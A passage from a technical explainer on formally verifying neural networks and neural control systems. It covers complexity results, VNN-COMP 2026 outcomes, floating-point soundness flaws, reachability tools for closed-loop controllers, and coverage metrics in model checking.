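Recurrent networks can be harder still to verify, because they feed their output or internal state back in at the next step and can run for any number of steps. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that whether a ReLU network in such a loop ever reaches a given set of states is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. This holds even for a network with one hidden layer and a single starting state. If the number of steps has a fixed limit, one can copy the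 network once for each step and verify the copies as one ordinary network.

A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, processes a sequence by letting each position use information from the others. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether any input makes a transformer encoder produce a chosen output. Encoders are simpler than some other kinds of transformer.

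| Network | Is there an input that gives the chosen result? |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward, no activation function | Solvable efficiently |
| Feed-forward with ReLU | NP-complete |
| ReLU network in a loop, unlimited steps | Undecidable |
| Transformer encoder, unlimited input length | Undecidable for some classes |
| Transformer encoder, limited input length | NP-complete or harder, depending on how the limit is written |
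| Transformer encoder, fixed number of bits per value | Decidable, but provably harder than NP in general |

Real language models have a maximum input length and a fixed number of bits per value, so the undecidability results do not apply to them directly. The hardness results are more relevant, but they concern the worst case, and a specific network may be much easier to verify.

### What verifiers can handle in practice

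Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools took part in the latest competition. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, and an extended track had six more with 245. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and no answer scored zero.

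The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. The α refers to how it automatically tunes the slopes of lower bounds, and the β to how it feeds information from splits back into the bounds. It answered 3,164 of the regular problems correctly (93.8 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It got one wrong, and on the other 208 it ran out of time or stopped without a result.

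Vibecheck came second with 3,108 correct answers and no wrong ones. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

The winner's results varied a great deal between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
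| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers, small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

ACAS Xu, a variant of the ACAS X system, was the test case for Reluplex. Some of the original runs never finished, and the rest took between seconds and days. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

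A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, yet the winner solved every VGG16 problem and failed on more than a third of the problems about tiny transformers. Some of the VGG16 problems allowed only one pixel to change, whereas the transformer problems allowed every pixel to change and involved operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The people who proposed the TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks had also removed problems that a basic form of linear bounds could solve, so the winner would probably do better on randomly chosen images.

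Most of the tools returned some results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 of these, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Seven other tools had 180 in total, including 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth.

These counts are minimums. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the overall winner claimed 123. Those claims may be correct, but the proposers had already removed the problems with easily found counterexamples, so other tools would probably not have exposed a false claim.

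Some benchmarks address this with problems whose answers are known. One turns logic puzzles with up to 100 variables into networks, much as in Bollig's construction. Four tools solved all 100 of its problems. Another hides counterexamples where standard searches are unlikely to find them, and α,β-CROWN made its only error on that benchmark. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to supply proofs that can be checked separately.

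The same tool won the previous year, solving 2,575 regular problems with no wrong answers in a field of seven ranked tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The increase to 3,164 does not measure progress, because the 2025 competition had only 16 regular benchmarks.

Some of these networks are about as large as those engineers might put in a vehicle or aircraft. The aerospace company Collins proposed three networks, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters each, that predict when aircraft parts will wear out, and seven tools solved every problem about them. Language models are far larger. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and more than ten million times as many as the competition's vision transformers.

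### Proofs around sampled inputs

Many of the competition's problems concern local robustness. The verifier takes one input, such as a photograph from a test set, and tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every image within a small distance of it. The distance is often a limit on how much each pixel's brightness can change, typically one or two steps on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 255.

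A local robustness proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look almost the same. Suppose the stopping robot's camera network recognises a pedestrian in a test photograph, and a verifier proves that altering each pixel by up to two brightness steps never changes its answer. The proof doesn't apply to the same pedestrian a metre to the left or in a raincoat, because those photographs differ from the original by far more than two steps. A network that labels every image "person" would also pass every local robustness test.

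Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier can prove robustness. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained to be easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, one network labelled 83.54 percent of the test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.04 percent for changes of up to two steps. For changes of up to eight steps, the figures for a similar network were 57.19 and 35.49 percent. Across six such networks, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5 percent of 60,000 problems, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

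If future images come from the same source as the test images, 66 percent is a reasonable estimate of how many would also pass. That estimate comes from statistical sampling, and there is no proof for any unchecked image.

Proofs can cover much more when a network has only a few inputs with clear meanings. The ACAS Xu properties apply to ranges of aircraft positions and speeds. Another benchmark covers control systems with two to six state variables. It requires a proof over the whole permitted range of states, and three tools solved all 12 of its problems.

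One language benchmark represents each sentence as a list of 30 numbers and draws a box around several rewordings of the same sentence, such as a question about whether a chatbot is human. The network should give the same answer throughout the box. The winning tool proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662, although some of those counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence.

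### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers. But computers normally use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round the result of each operation. In single precision, a common format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ therefore comes out as 0 instead of 1.

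Someone could use this to sabotage the two-neuron network:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 1 − ((2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴)

In exact arithmetic the added terms cancel, and the proof that y is at most 1.5 still holds. In single precision they add 1, so the input x = 1 gives y = 2.

The order of operations also affects the result. In double precision, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0 but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1, and parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such features of the computer they run on and change their classifications accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Jia and Rinard had given a similar warning in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020).

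How much this matters depends on whether someone has tampered with the network. Murray tested a formally verified certifier and found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers, but only for changes to the image of around a millionth or less. A search found none for changes of the size researchers normally study.

Murray then took a network that reads handwritten digits and added large biases that cancel each other in exact arithmetic. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network labelled differently. After making the same change to a CIFAR-10 network, Murray found 370 false certificates. Both counts are minimums, since the search could have missed some.

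Murray solves this by calculating how far rounding could move the outputs and requiring that much extra margin before issuing a certificate. Another option is a quantised network, which uses low-precision numbers such as small integers and can avoid floating point. However, *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports that verifying quantised networks bit by bit is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than any problem in NP.

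Rounding has also affected the results of VNN-COMP. In 2025, the organisers found that the same counterexample could violate the specification on one machine but not on another, because the outputs differed between hardware. They published two sets of results, one with no tolerance for numerical error and one with a tolerance of one millionth. The choice of tolerance changed the number of wrong answers for one tool, SobolBox, from 55 to 437.

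Tolerances can also make contradictory answers both count as correct. Suppose the claim about the original two-neuron network is that y is at most 1.00005. This is true, and a verifier can prove it. But if the rules allow an error of 0.0001, another tool can report x = 1 as a counterexample, because it gives y = 1, which is within 0.0001 of exceeding the limit.

In 2026 the competition's organisers ran every proposed counterexample on a fixed version of the same software and required its input to lie exactly within the permitted region. A counterexample could overturn another tool's claim of a proof only if its output violated the specification exactly. If the violation depended on a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that proposed the counterexample still earned full points. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. It makes borderline verdicts reproducible within the competition, but a different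 computer could still give a different result.

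## Proving safety when a neural network steers the system

A verifier can prove that a network gives acceptable outputs for every input in some region. But when the network steers a vehicle, each output moves the vehicle and so changes the next input. A small steering error may fade over the following steps or build up until the vehicle leaves the road. A safety proof therefore has to cover the network and the vehicle's motion together, over many steps.

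### The loop and its reachable set

Suppose the stopping robot also has to keep to the middle of a corridor. Let x be its distance in metres from the centre line, positive to the right and negative to the left. At each step a network reads x and outputs a sideways correction u, and the robot moves to x + u. The walls are 5 metres from the centre line, and the robot starts within 1 metre of it.

The network has the same two neurons as the one in the previous section, but different output weights:

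u = −½ ReLU(x) + ½ ReLU(−x)

This works out as −x/2, so the robot halves its distance from the centre line at every step and never comes near a wall.

Real systems have more variables and messier physics. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, use the general form

next x = x + (F(x) + u(x) + ε) · δ

Here x is a list of numbers such as position, heading and speed. F describes how the vehicle moves without any control, ε is a bounded disturbance such as wind, and δ is the length of a step. The usual specification requires the system to reach a goal region and avoid an unsafe one.

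The reachable set contains every state the system can enter from its starting states. Verifiers can rarely compute it exactly, so they compute an enclosure, a simpler shape that is certain to contain it. In the most basic method, the verifier starts with a box around the starting states and bounds the network's outputs over that box. It then puts both sets of bounds into the equations of motion, draws a new box around all possible results, and repeats this for the next step.

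If none of the boxes overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe for that many steps. An overlap is inconclusive, because the boxes may be too loose.

### How an enclosure outgrows the truth

If the robot is between −r and r, each of its two neurons outputs a value between 0 and r. Interval bounds therefore put u between −r/2 and r/2. Adding that range to the range of x gives a new box from −1.5r to 1.5r. This box includes the case where a robot on the far right steers further right, which the network never makes it do.

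| Step | Where the robot can really be | Enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 m | ±1 m |
| 1 | ±0.5 m | ±1.5 m |
| 2 | ±0.25 m | ±2.25 m |
| 3 | ±0.125 m | ±3.375 m |
| 4 | ±0.0625 m | ±5.0625 m |

At step 4 the enclosure touches both walls, although the robot is within 7 centimetres of the centre line.

Splitting stops the growth. If x is between 0 and r, the second neuron is off, u is between −r/2 and 0, and x + u is between −r/2 and r. The left half gives the mirror image, so the combined box is still ±r. If the verifier splits at zero on every step, the enclosure stays at ±1 metre. With more variables, however, the amount of computation grows quickly. Cutting each of six state variables into ten pieces gives a million boxes.

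Linear bounds do better here because they keep track of how u depends on x. ReLU(x) is never less than x, and between −r and r, ReLU(−x) is never more than (r − x)/2. Substituting these gives

x + u ≤ x − x/2 + (r − x)/4 = (x + r)/4

which is at most r/2. The same argument on the other side gives −r/2, so the enclosure halves at every step, exactly as the true range does.

Even with perfect knowledge of the network, a verifier can greatly overestimate the set of reachable states if it encloses them in the wrong shape. Suppose a square set of states rotates by 45 degrees at each step. An upright box around the rotated square must be √2 times as wide as the original, and the verifier then rotates that larger box in the next step. After eight steps the real set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. Researchers call this the wrapping effect.

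In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) measured this kind of growth for a simulated rover. They computed the states from which the rover might hit an obstacle, once with NNV, a tool they configured to enclose the set in a box at every step, and once by solving an equation on a grid of states. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's when looking half a second ahead, and 3.2 times as large at 2.5 seconds. But the grid method needed a million points for three state variables and would need a trillion for six at the same spacing, and any finite grid introduces some numerical error.

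### Better shapes, and working backwards

A zonotope is a shape with parallel opposite sides that can rotate without losing accuracy. Polynomial zonotopes can also have curved sides. Another option is a Taylor model. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a polynomial approximation plus an interval that bounds its worst error. The polynomial is a function of the starting state, so it tracks how the variables depend on one another.

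Taylor polynomials are most accurate near a single point and can be very poor over a wide set. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, give the example of 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. The Taylor series converges only when x is within 0.2 of zero, and an enclosure using a degree-10 Taylor polynomial is about 30 million times too wide. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted to the whole interval, gives an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide as the true range. The smooth switches that some controllers use to blend between modes cause similar problems. In closed-loop tests, Xie and Alanwar found that changing the type of polynomial turned some inconclusive results into proofs.

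A verifier can also start from the unsafe region and work backwards. To hit a wall on the next step, the corridor robot would have to be at least 10 metres from the centre line, which is outside the corridor. No state inside the corridor leads to a collision, so the proof is complete after one backward step.

The direction of the approximation depends on the property. To show that a system avoids an unsafe region, the verifier needs a set that includes every state that might enter that region, and a few extra states don't make the proof unsound. To show that the system reaches a goal, the verifier needs a set that includes only states certain to reach it, because a single wrongly included state could make the proof unsound.

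FABRIC computes reachable sets forwards for most of the time horizon and backwards for the last few steps. The system avoids the unsafe region if the final forward set doesn't overlap the states that might become unsafe and no earlier forward set touches the unsafe region. It reaches the goal if the final forward set lies entirely inside the set of states guaranteed to reach the goal.

### What the 2026 tools can prove

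The table shows Akinwande and colleagues' results for the largest network they tried on each of three systems. One forward run checks both reaching and avoiding, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each, so its column gives the total for both runs.

| System | State variables | Steps forwards + backwards | Forward analysis only | FABRIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart on a spring (TORA) | 4 | 15 + 5 | 3 s | 26 s |
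| Simplified car (Unicycle) | 4 | 47 + 3 | 2,928 s | 793 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 8 + 2 | 7,223 s | 14,841 s |

FABRIC was nearly four times as fast on the car but slower on the other two. On the aircraft, though, it saved time when checking the avoid property alone, taking 4,182 seconds. The backward steps for reaching the goal took the most time because the verifier has to confirm each candidate set with further forward runs.

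A larger speed-up came from branch-and-bound, which neural network verifiers already used. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduces CLIPPER, a tool that treats the network and the equations of motion as one large calculation, repeated for each time step. When its bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split either a neuron or the range of a state variable, including the range at an intermediate step. With the number of pieces fixed at 96, this method gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting region.

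CLIPPER was tested on 12 problems from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. The table covers the eight problems whose specifications appear to be true. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, and OvertPoly is the forward method that FABRIC was meant to improve on.

| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
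| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s | 12 s |
| Cart on a spring | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2 s | 562 s |
| Simplified car | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s | 3,941 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | No proof | Unsupported |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s | Unsupported |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 106 s | 7 s | Unsupported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No proof | No proof | Unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof | No proof | Unsupported |

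CLIPPER was 50 times as fast as OvertPoly on the car, a much bigger gain than FABRIC's, although the two papers used different networks. CORA was faster still on the car and the navigation problems. Akinwande and colleagues think this is because the reachable set rotates as the vehicle turns, which suits CORA's zonotopes better than CLIPPER's boxes. No tool in the comparison solved the docking problem, which has only four state variables, so the difficulty depends on more than the number of variables.

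These proofs cover narrow conditions. In the competition's version of the car problem, the car starts in a square 0.05 units wide, about ten units from its goal, with its heading known to within about half a degree. A square one unit wide contains 400 such starting squares, without counting other headings and speeds.

The CLIPPER comparison also replaces continuous motion with short, straight steps, during which the vehicle's rate of change stays constant. A proof about these steps doesn't automatically apply to the smooth motion of a real vehicle, or to what happens between steps.

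The competition uses continuous time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, July 2026) describes its latest round for neural controllers, in which CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach tackled the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. The organisers ran all four tools on the same hardware but chose not to rank them, partly because some benchmarks suit some tools better. The tools also analyse slightly different systems, because most of the controllers read the state at fixed intervals and hold their output until the next reading, but immrax can only model a controller that reacts continuously.

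The networks in the benchmarks are small. The cruise controller has five layers of 20 neurons and must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front suddenly slows down.

### Certificates for unlimited time

Reachable sets usually cover a fixed number of steps. A certificate is a function of the state. Checking it over one step can prove a property for all future steps, so error does not build up.

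A Lyapunov function V shows that a system settles at a target state. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and each step must reduce it by at least a fixed fraction κ. For the corridor robot, the distance from the centre line works because every step halves it. That distance is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the two-neuron network from the previous section.

A barrier function h is used to prove that a system never leaves a safe region. It is positive inside the region and zero on the boundary. For continuous motion, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) requires the rate of change of h to be at least −αh everywhere in the region, for some positive constant α. The system may approach the boundary, but its maximum rate of approach shrinks as it gets closer. If h starts at a positive value h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−αt) after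 t seconds, so it never reaches zero. In a corridor, for example, h could be the distance to the nearest wall.

People can seldom write down a suitable certificate function for a complicated system, so researchers train a second network to serve as one. In the counterexample-guided approach, a training program adjusts the certificate until it satisfies the conditions at a sample of states, and a verifier then searches the whole region for violations. Any violation is added to the training sample, and the cycle repeats until the verifier proves that the conditions hold throughout the region. Certified training instead uses the verifier's bounds during training to make the result easier to prove. Both approaches can also adjust the controller. The safety guarantee depends only on the final proof, so nobody has to trust the training.

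That final check takes some care, because α,β-CROWN works on boxes, while the region in which a certificate holds is usually curved. Li and colleagues therefore check that, for every state in the box, either V is at least some threshold ρ, or the next state is still in the box and V has fallen by the required fraction. Any system that starts with V below ρ then stays below it and approaches the target. Requiring V to fall everywhere in the box would often reject valid certificates, because a vehicle near a corner may leave the box.

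The verifier then checks the condition by branch-and-bound and can process tens of thousands of pieces of the box at once. Near the target, V and its rate of change are both almost zero, so tiny errors in the bounds matter. In continuous time, the proof therefore leaves out a small area around the target and shows only that the system enters that area and stays there.

Certificates are often hard to find, and a failed search leaves it unclear whether the controller is unsafe, the certificate is badly trained or the bounds are too loose.

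### Collision avoidance as a closed loop

The 186 ACAS Xu problems that three tools solved in 2026 each concern a network's output for one set of inputs. Solving them does not show whether two aircraft will collide, because that depends on a sequence of instructions and on how the pilot follows them.

A network can give a reasonable instruction at every step and still fail to keep aircraft apart. Suppose two aircraft approach each other at the same height, and the network steering one of them is proven always to tell it to climb or descend, either of which would be reasonable. If the network alternates between the two every second, starting with "climb", and the aircraft accelerates at a quarter of gravity in whichever direction it is told, it gains about 4 feet in the first second and another 4 in the next as it slows to a stop. After ten seconds it has climbed only 40 feet, compared with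 more than 200 if it had kept climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. The two aircraft are still well within the 100-foot limit for a near-collision, even though every instruction satisfied the proven property.

ARCH-COMP includes a closed-loop version of this task called VerticalCAS. Sasaki and colleagues describe nine networks, one for each instruction the system may have given a second earlier. Each network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons and takes three inputs: the height difference, the aircraft's climb rate and the time until the aircraft are no longer horizontally separated. It scores nine possible instructions, and the system selects the one with the highest score, which determines which network runs next. Keeping a separate network for each previous instruction lets designers discourage sudden reversals, but a proof about one network covers only one previous instruction.

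This switching makes verification difficult. If the enclosure includes states in which the system selects different instructions, the verifier has to follow each instruction separately. In the worst case, nine choices at each of ten steps give about 3.5 billion sequences. The pilot adds more possibilities, because even when the system reports no conflict, the model allows the pilot to accelerate upwards or downwards at an eighth of gravity, or not at all.

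The benchmark is also easier than real flight because the other aircraft always flies level. Even a complete proof would therefore not cover an encounter in which both aircraft manoeuvre.

### Steering by camera

All these controllers receive a few meaningful numbers. A camera supplies millions of pixels, and nobody can write a formula for which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. Researchers therefore replace the camera, the scene and sometimes the image network with something simpler. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu et al., 2025) surveys the main ways of doing this.

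One approach is to measure how often the image network makes each kind of mistake on a set of test images. For the stopping robot, this gives the share of people the network misses and the share of empty scenes in which it reports a person. A model of the whole system uses these rates as probabilities, and a probabilistic model checker calculates the chance of an accident. The result depends on the test images matching the conditions in which the robot works. Simple error rates also leave out how mistakes cluster.

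A perception contract states how the network's estimate relates to the true state. For example, it might state that the estimated distance to the nearest person never exceeds the true distance by more than 20 centimetres. At 1 metre per second, the robot in the earlier braking example needed 0.41 metres in front of a stationary obstacle before it could accelerate. Under this contract, it can accelerate safely if the estimate is more than 0.61 metres. The proof of this is an ordinary one that involves no images.

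Researchers must still show that the network satisfies the contract. Neural network verifiers can't do this, because the contract refers to the true distance, which is not one of the network's inputs or outputs. Researchers instead check the contract against labelled data, and the safety proof assumes that the contract also holds for images they haven't collected. The robot can't check the contract directly while driving either, because that would require the true distance.

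Contracts can be more flexible than a single error limit, for example by allowing larger errors at long range. One team used contracts to find the lighting conditions and sun angles in which an automated landing system was safe. They started with a wide range of conditions and narrowed it until the contract both fitted the data and was strong enough for the safety proof.

Researchers can also start by assuming that the image network may report anything, then compute the weakest restriction on its reports that keeps the vehicle safe. The people who train the network can use this restriction as a requirement. A runtime monitor can also check it if it refers only to the network's reports and not to the true state.

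Other methods keep the image network in the proof and model the images. One represents the scene as triangles and calculates exactly what an ideal pinhole camera would see from each position. It assumes that the real world looks like the model. The largest scenes in one such study had up to 800 triangle edges and took about an hour to analyse. These scenes are much simpler than a real street.

A generative network can produce more realistic images from a description of the vehicle's state. Joining it to the control network creates one larger network with only a few inputs, which existing tools can analyse. The resulting proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover a wet runway reflecting the sun if the generator never produces one. The generator's developers measured how much of the range of plausible images it captured, but the result is a statistical estimate.

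Lin and colleagues show how much a safety proof can depend on rare errors. They studied an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and uses a camera to stay within 10 metres of the runway's centre line. From simulated test images, they measured the network's errors in estimating the aircraft's position and heading. They assumed that an adversary could choose any errors within given limits at every moment for 20 seconds. The aircraft was provably safe with limits wide enough to include 99.68 percent of the observed errors. The proof failed when the limits were widened to include 99.7 percent, although changing two controller settings made the aircraft safe again.

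This is a demanding test, since real errors are unlikely to be the worst possible ones for 20 seconds in a row. But the proof doesn't cover the 0.32 percent of errors that exceed the limits. If the camera takes ten images a second and the errors are independent, there is a 47 percent chance of at least one such error in 20 seconds. One bad estimate would probably not send the aircraft off the runway, but a long run of them might, and someone would have to rule that out by other means.

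Random testing might not reveal the danger. In the same paper, Lin and colleagues studied a rover whose position estimate gets worse in the dark. They simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state on a grid. The proof method classified many states as unsafe that had looked safe in every run, and it produced specific sequences of errors that led to collisions.

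## Measuring how much of a system a proof constrains

A model checker returns a counterexample when a property fails, but when the property holds, most checkers stop without giving any further information, as Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi point out in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*. The stopping robot and a robot bolted to the floor therefore get the same result, since both meet the requirement "always, if p then next not m".

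A weak specification is a form of requirement gap. No tool can measure that gap directly, because that would require knowing what people want, but tools can measure how much of the model the specification constrains. Chockler and colleagues explain that this is useful because designers often write the specification for their own system, so a behaviour it leaves out has probably escaped the designer's attention too.

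### Specifications that hold for trivial reasons

A specification passes vacuously if it holds for a trivial reason, such as its condition never occurring. If a programmer accidentally fixes p as false in the robot's model, nobody ever appears in the robot's path in that model, so the stopping requirement holds whatever the motor does.

To detect a vacuous pass, a tool replaces part of the formula with something harder to satisfy and runs the check again. If the harder formula also holds, the original part made no difference. Replacing "next not m" with "false" gives "always not p", which holds in the faulty model and fails in the correct one. Removing the condition p gives "always next not m", which means the motor is off at every step after the first. The bolted robot satisfies this formula, so the tool would flag its pass as vacuous. The stopping robot fails it because it moves when the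 path is clear.

Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in 1997 that about 20 percent of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, such a pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment model. Ten years later, Ben-David, Fisman and Ruah noted that engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. If the robot has a maintenance mode that locks its wheels, the stopping requirement holds vacuously in that mode, and nothing needs fixing. Ben-David and colleagues proposed a narrower check for conditions that never occur, which in their experience always indicated a mistake.

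Some commercial tools included similar checks. Chockler and colleagues describe FormalCheck, which looked for conditions that never became true and recorded which variables and values the model checker never used. It also tried replacing the user's assumptions about the environment with "false". If those assumptions contradict each other, there are no executions to check, so every requirement passes.

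### Flipping one value at a time

The stopping robot passes the vacuity checks, but its requirement still leaves most of the robot's behaviour unconstrained. Testers often measure thoroughness by counting the states their tests visit. Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues explain in *A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking* that this count is useless for model checking, because a model checker visits every state and would always score 100 percent.

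In 1999, Hoskote and colleagues proposed making a small change to the model, called a mutation, and checking whether the property still holds. The tool flips one signal's value in one state and runs the check again. If the property now fails, the specification covers that state for that signal. If it still holds, the specification does not constrain the signal's value in that state.

The stopping robot has three reachable states: both outputs off, moving, and light on. Flipping m in the light-on state makes the robot move just after a person appears, which breaks the requirement. Flipping m in the moving state makes the robot stand still when the path is clear, which the requirement allows. Flipping m in the starting state doesn't break the requirement either, because the requirement only restricts m one step after p is true, and the robot never returns to its starting state. The specification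 therefore covers one of the three states for m.

Extra requirements raise the score:

| Requirements | States covered for m | States covered for a | A bad robot that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always, if p then next not m | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | One that never moves |
| Also: always, if not p then next m | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | One that starts with its motor on |
| Also: initially not m | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | One whose warning light never works |

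None of these requirements mentions the light, so its coverage stays at zero. An overall score can hide this. Hoskote and colleagues counted a state as covered if flipping at least one signal there broke the property, so the last row scores 100 percent even though the light could do anything. A separate score for each signal would show that the light is unconstrained.

The second requirement raises coverage but poorly describes what people want, because it forbids the robot from stopping to recharge when its path is clear. Together, the three requirements fix m at every step and amount to a copy of the robot's program. Katz and colleagues had proposed a metric that reported full coverage only when the system behaved exactly like the most permissive system that satisfies the specification. Chockler and colleagues rejected this as too strict, since a specification ought to be much more abstract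 than its implementation. For the same reason, a team that aims for 100 percent coverage may end up requiring details that nobody cares about.

### How the definition changes the score

A better requirement would be that if the path is always eventually clear, the robot always eventually moves. Whether this requirement covers the moving state depends on how the tool flips m. If m is off every time the robot enters that state, the robot never moves and the requirement fails. If m is off on only one visit, the robot still moves on later visits and the requirement holds.

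Chockler and colleagues call these two versions structure coverage and node coverage. With the original stopping requirement and the new one, structure coverage for m is two of three states and node coverage is one of three. A state can also count toward node coverage but not structure coverage. Suppose a lamp is permanently on and its specification requires it to be either always on or always off. Flipping the signal on every visit leaves the lamp always off, so the specification still holds, but flipping it on a single visit violates the specification. A further version, tree coverage, counts a state if flipping the signal on some set of visits breaks the specification.

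Another option is to fix a signal at one value throughout the system. Fixing m at "off" produces the bolted robot, which passes the original requirement, so this mutation reveals the requirement's main weakness. After adding "always, if not p then next m", fixing m at either value breaks a requirement. m is then covered by this measure, although flipping m in one state at a time still shows that the starting state is uncovered.

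Some mutations are uninformative. If a tool deleted states instead of changing them, any safety property that held before would still hold, because removing executions cannot introduce a bad one, and so every safety specification would score zero.

The simplest algorithm repeats the whole model check for each state and each signal. Repeating the largest satellite check by Dennis and colleagues for each of its 16,609 states would take about two and a half years per signal. Chockler and colleagues found a faster method for node coverage. Many model checkers combine the system with an automaton that recognises forbidden executions, then check whether the combined system allows any execution. This search already finds which pairs of system state and automaton state are reachable and which could lead to a violation. The specification covers a state if flipping the signal there would take the system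 from a reachable pair to one that could lead to a violation. Chockler and colleagues implemented this method in COSPAN, the program that powered FormalCheck.

### Which parts of the model a proof uses

Proof-based coverage is the share of the model's parts that a proof needs. The stopping robot's model has four parts: a starting value and an update rule for each of its two outputs. The proof of the stopping requirement uses only the update rule for m, so its coverage is one of four. Adding the requirement "always, if not p then next m" leaves coverage unchanged, because its proof uses the same rule. Adding "initially not m" raises coverage to two of four, but both parts that describe the light remain unused.

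The score depends on how finely the tool divides the model. The proof of the original requirement uses only the half of the rule for m that applies when p is true. If the programmer had written the rule as two separate branches, the tool would show that the proof doesn't depend on the branch for a clear path.

The two kinds of metric give different results when a system has redundancy. Suppose an independent second cut-off also turns the motor off when p is true. Disabling either cut-off alone leaves the requirement true, so a metric that disables one component at a time counts neither as covered. A proof needs only one of them, and which one it uses depends on the solver. In 2017 Ghassabani and colleagues therefore distinguished parts that every minimal proof needs from parts that only some minimal proofs need. Safety engineers often add redundancy, so an uncovered component may be a backup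 rather than a sign of a weak specification.

### What full coverage leaves out

Chockler and colleagues exclude signals that the environment sets. The stopping robot does not control p, so flipping p would not be a change to the robot. This is the right choice for measuring what a specification requires of the robot, but it means the robot can score 100 percent even if its camera will miss the child behind the trolley.

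Engineers could add the camera to the system and treat the person's true position as the input. A metric could then test whether the specification constrains the camera's output. But the model would still need a description of when the camera makes mistakes, and coverage cannot show whether that description is accurate.

Coverage is also limited to behaviours in the model. The stopping robot's model has no variable for sliding on a wet floor, so there is nothing to flip. If the designer forgot that the robot can roll backwards down a ramp, that behaviour will be missing from the model and probably from the specification, and neither kind of metric will detect the omission.

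A fully covered specification can also be wrong. Suppose the designer misunderstands the purpose of the light and programs it to come on when the path is clear. If the same designer writes requirements that fix the light's value in every state based on this misunderstanding, the proof succeeds with full coverage even though the light signals the opposite of what it should. High coverage rules out one kind of weakness, where parts of the model could change without breaking any requirement.

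### AI agents that raise the coverage of chip designs

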